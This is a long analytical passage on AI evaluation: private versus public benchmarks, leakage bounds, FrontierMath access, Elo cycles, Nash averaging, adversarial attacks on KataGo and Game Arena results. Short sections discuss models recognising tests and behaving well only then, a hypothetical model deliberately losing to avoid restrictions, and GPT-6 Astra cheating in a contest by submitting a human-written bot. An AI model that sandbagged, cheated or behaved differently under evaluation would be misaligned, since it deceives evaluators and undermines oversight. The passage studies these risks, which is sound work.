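Truong and colleagues prove that no published fixed test is safe in every case. For any test that omits some tasks, they can construct a world where the model that scores highest on the test isn't the best for society, by taking a lower-scoring model and adding an untested task at which it excels. This is a worst case, and a published test can still work well if training for it also improves the skills it omits.

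Their remedy is to draw one task at random from the evaluator's private set and use the score on it as the whole result. The developer has to train before the draw, so its best strategy is to maximise the average score over all tasks, weighting each task by how likely it thinks that task is to be drawn.

In a single round, the benefit comes from secrecy, not from the random draw. A secret test containing all the evaluator's tasks would have the same expected score, so it would give the developer the same incentive with much less noise. Drawing only a few tasks becomes useful when the evaluator tests repeatedly and publishes the tasks afterwards.

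The incentive also depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator can test. In the example, the evaluator had no test for translation or safe advice, and the developer trained for them only because it thought the evaluator might have one. If the developer guesses correctly that the evaluator can test only coding and maths, secrecy achieves nothing.

### What a wrong belief can cost

Truong and colleagues limit the damage with a bound:

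loss ≤ 4B × distance

The loss is how far the model's weighted average score falls below the best achievable one. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on the same task. The distance between the weights the developer expects and the socially relevant ones is half the sum of their absolute differences, so it runs from 0 for identical weights to 1 for no overlap.

In the example with the published test, the developer expects weights of ½, ½, 0 and 0, while the relevant weights are all ¼. The distance is ½ and B is 1, so the bound is 2, or 200 percentage points, while the actual loss is 15 points. Since the loss cannot exceed B, the bound is useful only when the distance is below ¼.

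The constant is twice as large as it needs to be because one step of the proof doubles a quantity. A constant of 2B is enough, and the corrected bound is useful up to a distance of ½.

### Each published task leaks information

A score based on one task is very noisy. If a model passes 80% of pass-or-fail tasks, the result of a single task has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Averaging over k tasks divides the variance by roughly k, so the standard error of the average is about 40/√k points.

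Using more tasks gives a steadier score but tells the developer more about what the evaluator tests. Truong and colleagues assume that the evaluator publishes the tasks it used after each round. If |F| is the total number of relevant tasks and the developer has seen m of them, their bound is

loss ≤ 4Bm / (m + |F|)

With 1,000 tasks and 100 seen, the bound is 0.36B. It reaches B when m is a third of |F|, or about 333 tasks. Beyond that point it is uninformative, because the loss can't exceed B anyway. Truong and colleagues write that the loss itself tends to 4B over time, but their own definitions rule this out. With the corrected constant, the bound remains useful until m equals |F|.

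The table shows the trade-off after ten rounds with 1,000 relevant tasks, for a model that passes 80% of them.

| Tasks per round | Standard error of each score | Tasks seen after ten rounds | Bound with 4B | Bound with 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 points | 10 | 0.04B | 0.02B |
| 10 | 12.6 points | 100 | 0.36B | 0.18B |
| 25 | 8 points | 250 | 0.80B | 0.40B |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 500 | Not useful | 0.67B |
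| 100 | 4 points | 1,000 | Not useful | Not useful |

Even a standard error of 4 points is too large to distinguish closely matched models, and a test with that precision loses both guarantees within ten rounds.

These figures also depend on a strong assumption about the developer. The proof assumes that it starts with exactly the right beliefs and holds them as firmly as if they rested on |F| earlier observations. The theorem as printed gives those beliefs the weight of only one observation, which would make the bound 4Bm/(m + 1), already 2B after a single task. The useful version therefore assumes a developer that updates its beliefs slowly, and a real one might learn much faster.

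A leak does harm only if the evaluator's tasks don't represent what people need, because a developer that learned to predict a representative sample would train for the right things.

### Adding tasks in neglected areas

Truong and colleagues therefore propose that the evaluator keep correcting its selection. In each round, it finds a neglected area and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks in and around that area. If ρ is 10%, the original bias halves in about seven rounds. What the developer has learned also goes out of date. If the evaluator published ten tasks per round, the developer would have only about 100 current observations (10/0.1), so with 1,000 relevant tasks the leakage bound would level off at 0.36B. The printed theorem omits the factor of 4B and would give 0.09.

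The evaluator has to find the gaps first. Truong and colleagues suggest looking in incident reports, audits and user complaints. They show that complaints point to the right gaps if users encounter all tasks equally often and complain more about worse failures. But users can't complain about failures they don't notice, such as wrong answers that look right.

Adding tasks is also slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large test suite from Stanford, added about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

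They also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round. With 1,000 tasks, ρ at 10% and the 40-point standard deviation, it gives about four. The standard error would then be 20 points, far too large for a leaderboard. The number is so low because the formula adds the score's variance to the loss from leakage, as if one unit of each mattered equally. In one of their simulations, the formula gave about ten tasks when the best number was three. In another, it gave about 12 when the best was 34, although many other numbers did almost as well.

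For their main experiment, Truong and colleagues estimated eight underlying skills from 48 models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. They then built a simulated pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator had 90 of these tasks, which covered only four of the skills, and the developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight.

When the test was secret, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on came close to the best possible result. Publishing the test prevented this, however many tasks it contained. In the repeated game, the loss from leakage kept growing unless the evaluator made corrections, in which case it rose at first and then fell.

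However, the losses from leakage were small. In one chart they stay below about 0.006, while the evaluator's utility elsewhere in the experiment is mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. Another chart, which adds up the losses over 200 rounds, implies an average of up to about 0.04 per round, and it is unclear why the two differ. The experiment involved no real developer and no newly trained model. Its fixed budget also means that improving one skill always worsens another, whereas a larger model often improves at many things at once.

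A second simulation, by Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, gave a more mixed result. It modeled a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. Making benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most of them but widened it on a few. The outcome depended on which skills the hidden scoring rewarded, so secrecy didn't make up for measuring the wrong skills. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence about the real market.

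### What outsiders can check

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce accountability. Age of LLM, the war game, and Game Arena made opposite choices about this.

| | Age of LLM | Game Arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game software | Private, but researchers can ask for access | Public |
| Game records | Public | Public |
| Prompts | Public, without two hints that the models received | Public |
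| Recounting the results | Anyone can | Anyone can |
| Looking for software bugs | Needs the designer's permission | Anyone can |
| Running new games | Needs the designer's permission | Anyone who pays for the models can |

The records alone are enough for a fairly thorough check. Ricci had Claude Opus 4.8 recalculate every statistic in the Age of LLM study from the raw replays. Claude Opus 4.8 was also a contestant, which Ricci discloses as a possible conflict of interest, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

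The records can't show how the software handles situations that never came up. In Age of LLM, for example, both players are supposed to lose if they launch nuclear bombs on the same turn. This didn't happen in any of the 54 matches, so an outsider without the code can't tell whether the rule works.

Nobody can reproduce either set of games exactly. Ricci let the models choose their moves with some randomness, so replaying the same map produces a different game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the companies' public services, and companies sometimes withdraw old models. Outsiders can only recount the original games or play new ones.

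Keeping the Age of LLM software private probably adds little protection against memorisation. The printed prompt explains the rules and all the replays are public, so a developer could write a close copy. The random maps and changing opponents protect against memorisation more, and would even if the code were public.

Because Game Arena's code is public, a developer can also use it to run millions of practice games in the same format as the test, so a high rating may partly reflect practice. Google has a conflict of interest because it runs the platform and makes the Gemini models, which took the top two places in both chess and Werewolf in the first study. Public code and records let others look for favouritism.

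Publishing the software therefore seems better for games like these. Secrecy matters more for fixed questions, because a leaked answer stays useful.

### Who should hold the secret?

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, is a well-documented case of unequal access. When OpenAI introduced o3, it reported a score of just over 25%, while earlier models had scored below 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, revealed only around then that OpenAI had paid for it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing this earlier, and mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding.

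According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the solutions to all but 50, a holdout set that Epoch AI was still finalising. In a statement reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a "verbal agreement" that the materials would not be used for training.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by learning which topics it covers or by choosing the model version that scores highest. OpenAI's competitors didn't have that opportunity.

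A holdout of 50 problems can also be too small to reveal a fairly large advantage. If a model scored 25% on the 250 problems with solutions its developer could see and 15% on the other 50, the ten-point gap would not be statistically significant.

Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, about 19 months after announcing the benchmark, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the benchmark.

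Publishing a test doesn't guarantee quick repairs. SWE-bench Verified was public, yet OpenAI took 18 months to withdraw its support. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaned-up subset. An evaluator could publish much of this about a private test without revealing its questions.

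Some developers also get more attempts than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let companies test several private versions of a model without having to publish them all. Shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard and 16 on the image leaderboard. Cohere tested four in the same period. If 27 versions are equally good, the luckiest will typically score about two standard errors above its true level.

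A private test can leak by accident, too. The coding company Cursor helped train Grok 4.5, and an old copy of Cursor's code ended up in the training data. Cursor acknowledges that this gave the model an advantage on its CursorBench test, but doesn't know how large. Even without an accident, an evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model.

One alternative is to ask questions that nobody has answered yet, so there is no solution to leak. Epoch AI does this in a newer collection of unsolved mathematics problems. It charges for access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and promises on the collection's *FrontierMath* page to grant access uniformly, with no exclusive deals. This treats developers more equally, although the fee may exclude smaller ones. The supply of problems also shrinks as models solve them.

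### When the model recognises the test

A model may work out that it is being tested even if its developer never sees the test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute, a UK government body, tested whether a pre-release model behaved as intended, the model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes a similar trend in OpenAI's models.

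This evaluation awareness could make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of trials when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, 29 trials would give the tester a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, the overall failure rate drops to 0.4%, and the tester needs 748 trials for the same chance.

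The 96% figure doesn't show that any test is this badly distorted, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it normally would. If the model suspects a test just as often in ordinary use, it can't tell the two apart, and any caution this causes will carry over to real work. The worrying case is a model that often suspects a test when it is in one but rarely does elsewhere, so evaluators need to measure both rates.

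AIAIAI.FYI recommends that evaluators use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that a scenario is a test. A more capable model will probably notice smaller inconsistencies, so the evaluator's job gets harder as models improve.

Evaluators can also monitor models during real work, as OpenAI does with the models it uses internally. They then don't have to disguise a test as real work, but they can't choose the situations, and rare ones may never come up.

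Open contests avoid part of the problem by telling the model its goal. Game Arena's poker prompt instructs each model to maximise its expected winnings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that a model without this instruction might reasonably protect its chips or try to be entertaining. Telling a model that it is in a contest does no harm if the aim is to measure how well it can play.

A model could still lose on purpose, for example if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions on its use. Its rating would then understate its ability, and the game results alone might not show why it lost.

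Open contests also can't show how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest using the game Werewolf to study deception safely. A model that plays a werewolf well can deceive other models, but it lies because the role requires it, so its play is weak evidence of whether it would lie to a user who trusted it.

Bad behaviour in a contest is more informative than good behaviour. GPT-6 Astra showed that it would sometimes cheat even in a public competition when it entered a human-written bot as its own at the live StarCraft event. Fair play there would not have shown that it also plays fairly in private.

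## What does a rating against other models show, and what does it leave out?

A rating from head-to-head games shows how a model compares with the opponents it played. If every model in a pool gains 200 points of true strength, their chances of beating each other don't change, so the ratings stay the same. Ratings that haven't changed in a year could mean that the models didn't improve or that they all got much better.

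A single Game Arena chess rating means little on its own, because it depends on which model is set to 0. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave 0 to DeepSeek V3.2, the weakest model in their first study. On that scale, Gemini 3 Flash Preview had 1,297 and o3 had 1,009. In the November ranking by Plomecka and colleagues, the weakest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it has the 0, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview has 1,215 and o3 has 931. Both models' ratings are about 80 points lower there, but the gap between them is nearly the same, at 284 points instead of 288. A chess player might take 1,297 for the rating of a casual club member, but it only measures how far Gemini 3 Flash Preview is above DeepSeek V3.2.

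### What anchors can fix

One kind of anchor is an unchanging opponent from outside the pool. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had the models play the chess engine Stockfish at several skill levels, each with an approximate rating on an established list of chess engines. A model that scores above 50% against one level and below 50% against the next gets a rating between those of the two levels.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call this calibration approximate, and less reliable outside the range of the engine levels. A model that loses every game to the weakest level could be slightly or vastly worse than that level. Language models, unlike engines, can also lose by proposing illegal moves. On Game Arena, a model that proposes four in a row forfeits the game, so a low rating may partly reflect trouble keeping track of the board. Many games also have no suitable engine. Werewolf, for example,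 which the models play by talking, has nothing like Stockfish's skill levels.

The other kind of anchor is a group of old models. When 16 new models were added to the first 23 on Game Arena, Plomecka and colleagues held the average rating of 15 unchanged models at its original value of about 165. A new model that is 200 points better than its predecessor can then get a rating 200 points higher.

Even with the average rating held fixed, an unchanged model's rating can move when the pool changes. GPT-5.5 dropped from 311 to 284, while GPT-5.4 mini rose from 62 to 81. The gap between the best and worst of the 15 models shrank from 248 points to 202. Seven of the 15 ended up outside their original 95% confidence intervals, far more than chance would explain. Those intervals account for chance in the games against the original pool, but not for a change in the pool itself.

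A likely reason is that one number has to summarise ten games. Plomecka and colleagues found that two models' ratings differ by 235 points on average in a single game, but by only 92 overall. No overall rating fits all the games, so the best-fitting one depends on which opponents a model met and how often. In their first ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were four points apart overall. When the two models played each other, Sol won all eight chess games, while Opus 5 won 54 of 68 games across four other board games.

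The software also affects the rating. Eight of the first 23 models played again under an updated harness, and their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 gaining the most. Plomecka and colleagues left these eight out of the anchor, the group of models whose average rating is held fixed. If they had included all 23, every rating in the new table would have been about 23 points lower.

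The set of anchor models also shrinks over time. Three of the 15 (o3, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.20 Reasoning) stopped playing in early October. Gemini 4 Carbon arrived later and never played them, so it can be compared with them only through other models. As more old models retire, linking the newest models to the original scale takes more of these indirect comparisons, and errors can build up.

### Who else is playing

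Grok 4 came third of ten in Game Arena's first poker tournament, winning 27 big blinds per 100 hands, just behind o3, which won 30. But o3 won most of its matches against seven of its nine opponents and half against another, while Grok 4 won most of its matches against only three. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that Grok 4's high total came from large margins against some opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most lopsided result in the tournament.

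GPT-5 mini lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands. In poker, one player's losses are other players' winnings, so the other nine models gained an average of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands, when they would have averaged zero without it. If Grok 4 took the average amount from GPT-5 mini, it won about 19 big blinds per 100 hands from everyone else. If it took twice the average, it won only about 7 from the others and might not have come third without GPT-5 mini in the field.

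Taking chips from weak players is a real poker skill, and Game Arena prompts models to exploit an opponent's habits. Grok 4's third place is therefore a valid result, but it depends on which models took part. When its opponent opened with a raise, Grok 4 raised again 57% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-5.2, the next most aggressive model. This worked well in a field with several weak players, but stronger opponents might have exploited it.

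### When one number can't describe the results

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings can fail completely when players form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors. The table gives each player's win rate against the others. The last column gives the ratings after a second scissors player joins, counting a game between the two scissors players as a draw.

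| Player | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Elo rating | Rating with a second scissors player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | – | 0% | 100% | 0 | +92 |
| Paper | 100% | – | 0% | 0 | −92 |
| Scissors | 0% | 100% | – | 0 | 0 |

If three players each always beat one opponent and always lose to the other, each wins half of their games, so all three get the same rating. The ratings then give each player a 50% chance in every game, although every result is certain.

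With the second scissors player added, rock has two opponents it always beats, and paper has two it always loses to. Rock's rating ends up 183 points above paper's, which implies that rock should beat paper 74% of the time, even though rock always loses to paper. Copying one player changed the ranking without any player changing strategy. The same thing could happen on a leaderboard if one company entered several very similar models.

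Cycles also occur between real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues compared an older Go program, Zen, with two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. The first version used a network that evaluates positions, and the second used a network that proposes moves. The first beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

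Their remedy gives each player two extra numbers, x and y, and adds this term to the rating gap between players A and B:

x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B

The term lets the model predict that rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, which no single rating can do together. The model with this term correctly predicted the favourite in all three Go pairings, but players no longer fit on a simple ranked list.

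Elo can also mispredict results when there is no cycle. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula predicts that A will beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If A actually wins 70% or 95% of those games, the order A, B, C is still correct, but the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C doesn't equal the gap between A and C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues in its full title that real-world games are "transitive, not additive", though it notes that players have observed cycles in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II.

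### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, a rating method that adding copies of a player doesn't distort. It is based on a game in which two people each secretly pick a player to compete for them. At a Nash equilibrium, neither person can do better by changing only their own strategy. If the players are rock, paper and scissors, each person picks each one a third of the time at equilibrium. A player's rating is its average result against the equilibrium mix.

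If a second scissors player joins, the two scissors players split one third of the picks. Rock and paper still get a third each, and every rating stays at zero. When more than one mix qualifies, the method uses the most even one.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns, though, that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks even when many results are available. This could happen with Game Arena's poker results. GPT-5.2 beat all nine opponents, so anyone choosing a player by match win rate should always pick it. Nash averaging would then rate every other model only on its matches against GPT-5.2. Both o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 won 42% of those, so they would tie regardless of their results against their eight other opponents.

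*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to tests where people or models choose the questions. In its imaginary game, one player picks a prompt and two others, the king and the rebel, each pick a model to answer it. The king gains when its model gives the better answer, and the rebel gains when the king's model does worse. The prompt player gains when the two answers differ in quality, so it looks for prompts that separate the models. The rebel also pays a penalty for picking the same model as the king, which stops both from settling on one favourite. A model's rating depends on how much the king would lose by switching to it.

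A game like this can have many equilibria, and adding copies of a model or prompt can change which one the usual method chooses. Liu and colleagues therefore use a measure of spread that treats near-identical models or prompts as one option.

They also simulated what might happen if developers pursued each kind of rating. At every step, a new model joined with whatever mix of skills would earn the highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in skills that were common in the starting prompts, while under the equilibrium ratings they stayed more varied. The simulation used made-up skills and no real developers, so it shows a possible incentive rather than what companies have done.

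### Rating each role

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adapted this game to Werewolf by replacing the prompt with a role. One imaginary player picks a role, and two others pick models and compare their win rates in that role. Suppose model A wins 60% of its games as a werewolf and model B wins 40%, but both win 55% as villagers. The player who picks the role gains 20 points by choosing werewolf and nothing by choosing villager. Roles in which the models' win rates differ more therefore get more weight. The method also gives less weight to differences that could be noise.

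A single win rate would hide how a model's performance varies by role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning both did poorly as the Seer, who learns other players' roles at night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that both models struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role.

The game-theoretic method ranked all eight models in the same order as Elo and two voting methods, although its ratings separated the top models more clearly. Its main benefit here was showing where each model was weak.

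### Is the cycle real?

The Werewolf results showed that a cycle in a small tournament can be noise. The full set of 31,472 games contained no cycles, but when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 games, they found an average of about two cycles per sample. The average fell to 0.05 when the samples were as large as the full set.

Luck produces cycles easily when models are closely matched. Suppose three models are equally good and each pair plays until one of them is ahead. The eight possible combinations of winners are equally likely, and two of them are cycles, so a tester would see a cycle a quarter of the time even though no model has any special advantage over another.

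The Werewolf result doesn't rule out every kind of cycle. It combines all the roles, so an advantage that model A has over model B as a werewolf could disappear in the total. The result also doesn't apply to other games. The AlphaGo and Zen results formed a cycle even though Go has no hidden information or teammates.

### The opponent who isn't in the pool

Even a model that beats every opponent in a pool may have a serious weakness. An agent's exploitability is how much worse it would do than a perfect player if its opponent were chosen to beat it. In Kuhn poker, a first player whose opponent knows their strategy loses 1/18 of a chip per hand with perfect play and 1/6 with the best predictable strategy, so the predictable strategy's exploitability is 1/9 of a chip per hand.

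An agent's results against a pool of opponents give a minimum for its exploitability, because the most damaging possible opponent would do at least as much harm as the worst one in the pool. The results don't give a maximum unless the pool includes that most damaging opponent. For example, someone who always plays rock would beat a hundred opponents who always play scissors, but would lose every game to one who always plays paper.

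The best-known real example comes from Go. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games. They won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The method is simple enough for human experts to learn and use without a computer's help.

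An ordinary rating would barely change if a single opponent beat the agent almost every time. Suppose KataGo plays 99 normal opponents and beats each 95% of the time, then plays one that beats it 97% of the time. Its average score falls only from 95% to about 94%.

A larger pool of strong Go programs might not have revealed the problem either. Without further training, the attack also worked on other superhuman programs, so they shared at least part of the weakness. If none of them could exploit it, games among them might never have exposed it. The same might be true of language models trained on similar data. All 39 models in Game Arena's November ranking come from four companies.

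The weakness was hard to repair. Wang and colleagues report that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested further defences, including replacing KataGo's usual neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. The new program reached a superhuman level, though it took longer to train and was weaker with the same computing power. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

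### Searching for a better response

Training a special opponent for every agent takes a lot of compute. Generating several responses to the agent and keeping the most damaging one takes less. *AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 150 invented planning scenarios, such as a humanitarian evacuation. One side had a fixed plan, and the other either sampled one response or picked the best of several.

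The planner won 90% of a simple simulation against one response and 82% against the best of eight. Kapanova and colleagues also scored the two sides' plans against each other, on a scale where 0.5 means the plans are equally good.

| Responses to choose from | Planner's score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.518 |
| 2 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.480 |

The changes are small, but they reverse the conclusion. The planner looks better than its opponent with one or two responses and worse with four or more. Its score was still falling at 16 responses, so the experiment didn't find the worst case.

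AdvPlan-Bench measures exploitability only loosely. Its score subtracts one plan's quality from the other's, so the highest-quality response always scores best, whatever the planner did. An exploiter looks for a particular weakness, as the KataGo attackers did, and may play badly otherwise. Kapanova and colleagues also say their benchmark provides no evidence about real-world decisions.

The overall average of 82% also doesn't show the large differences between scenarios. Against the best of eight responses, the planner won every maritime and humanitarian scenario but only 47% of those that combined several kinds of operation. For someone relying on the planner for combined operations, the 47% is more relevant than the average.

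### Why use relative ratings at all?

A rating against other models is often the best measure available. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that once programs are far stronger than people, they can only really be evaluated against each other. Nobody has an answer key for a negotiation or a game of Werewolf, but an evaluator can still see who did better. A buyer choosing between two models also doesn't need an absolute scale, because only the difference between them matters.

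Rankings have proved steadier than ratings. After the 16 new models joined Game Arena, only two of the 105 pairs among the 15 unchanged models swapped places, and no model moved by more than one position relative to the others. GPT-5.5 lost 27 points but still had the highest rating of the 15. Plomecka and colleagues also cite *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), which compared ranking methods against a known correct order. Elo was a reliable baseline in that comparison, although another method did better on Atari game data.

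Low exploitability isn't always the right goal, either. As the Kuhn poker example showed, perfect play doesn't earn the most against a flawed opponent. A company whose negotiating agent deals with ordinary customers may reasonably care most about average results. The worst case matters more if people have a reason to study the agent and attack it.

### What to report with a rating

Plomecka and colleagues state that their ratings depend on the models, games and results included, so a reader needs those details to interpret a rating. The table lists what a report should include, using Gemini 4 Carbon's overall rating of 424 on November 11, 2026, as an example.

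| What to report | Gemini 4 Carbon on Game Arena |
| --- | --- |
| Pool | 39 models from four companies, six of which retired before Carbon could play them |
| Anchor | The average of 15 unchanged models, fixed at about 165 |
| Number of games | 3,739 |
| 95% interval | 416 to 432, for this pool only |
| Results by game or role | First in six games, second in two, last in Dots and Boxes, and no poker |
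| Worst pairing | Claude Fable 5.2 at Dots and Boxes, where the ratings imply that Carbon would win less than 1% of games |

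## Which abilities do these tests measure, and do the results carry over?

On Game Arena, strong chess results did not always carry over to poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested leading models of February 2026, eight of which played all three games in the study, chess, poker and Werewolf. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess and Werewolf but lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands at poker, where GPT-5.2 led. Claude Opus 4.5 was second to last of the eight at chess but made a profit at poker.

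| Model | Chess rating | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,325 | −15 | 0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1,297 | +5 | −0.36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 | −5.28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 | −6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +13 | −3.67% |

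Luck doesn't explain these reversals. At poker, the 95% interval runs from 12 to 24 big blinds for Claude Opus 4.5 and from −19 to −11 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. At chess, Gemini leads by more than 1,000 points.

The overall similarity between the games' rankings of the models is harder to determine. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For these eight models, it is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.02 between chess and poker. With only eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so none of these is.

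If coping with hidden information were a single ability, Werewolf results should agree more closely with poker results than with chess results, but there is no sign of that here. One possible reason is that Werewolf players learn about each other by talking, while these poker players couldn't talk and had to learn from past bets and the cards shown after each hand.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost at poker partly because it folded too often. When its opponent opened with a raise, it folded 43.8% of the time, the highest rate in the tournament, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.2. It may have misjudged the odds or been cautious, and its score can't show which.

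Results carry over much better between versions of the same game, at least in chess. The models all favoured one opening, the Sicilian Defence, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second tournament in which games began from 20 popular openings. Of the 11 models, only the top two changed places. The original ranking therefore didn't depend on how well each model knew one opening.

Making a game longer can reverse the result. *So Long Sucker*, a January 2026 experiment, used a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, in which a player must eventually betray an ally to win. In short games of about 17 turns, GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash won 9%. In games of about 54 turns, GPT-OSS 120B won 10% and Gemini 3 Flash won 90%. The rules were otherwise the same, so the short games would not have predicted which of the two models did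 better in the long ones.

### Six abilities from ten games

Plomecka and colleagues tried to work out which abilities each of the ten games in their suite requires. They recruited 15 AI researchers, all game specialists or enthusiasts and none of them authors of the study, to score the games from 0 to 5 on six abilities:

- planning several turns ahead
- tactics, or spotting immediate threats and constraints
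- spatial reasoning about the board
- belief, or working out what is hidden
- social reasoning about what other players think and want
- language

The table gives the average scores for five of the games. In Dark Hex, players try to connect two sides of a board but discover an opponent's stone only when they try to play on the same cell. In Bargaining, two players divide items, and neither knows how much the other values them. Word Association is a team game of one-word clues.

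| Game | Planning | Tactics | Spatial | Belief | Social | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Dark Hex | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Poker | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Bargaining | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Word Association | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.745 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed less about the five games with hidden information, where alpha ranged from 0.34 to 0.70, than about the five where everything is visible, where it ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. The lowest figure, for Dark Hex, comes from only four people because raters skipped games they didn't know.

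The ten games also can't separate all six abilities. Games that scored high on planning nearly always scored high on tactics, and the same was true of belief and social reasoning. The correlation is about 0.92 for both pairs. A model that is good at inferring hidden facts but poor at understanding other players would be hard to identify. Adding a game like Minesweeper, which hides information but has no other players, would help.

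Plomecka and colleagues build a model's profile by averaging its game results, weighting each game by its score for the ability in question. The profile is therefore calculated from the same game results and doesn't measure the six abilities separately. It also depends on which games a model has played. Gemini 4 Carbon is at or near the top on all six abilities, including belief, although it hasn't played poker, the game that scored highest on belief. Claude Opus 5 has no current rating in Word Association, so its language score comes almost entirely from Bargaining and poker.

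A stricter test would use the profiles to predict how models do at a game outside the suite. If the profiles predicted this better than the overall ratings did, that would be evidence that the distinctions between the six abilities are real.

### The November ranking

The table shows the five highest-rated models on November 11, 2026, with their ranks in six of the ten games. Most games had 39 models, but Word Association had 37 and poker 28.

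| Model | Overall rating | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Dark Hex | Bargaining | Word Association | Poker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1 | 39 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Not played |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Not played |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 5 | Not played |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

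The best models are good at most games, but a high overall rating doesn't guarantee a good result in any particular game. Some newer models still did well at chess but poorly at poker. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, ranked sixth of 39 at chess and last of 28 at poker. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked fourth at chess and fifth at poker, so not all Gemini models have this weakness.

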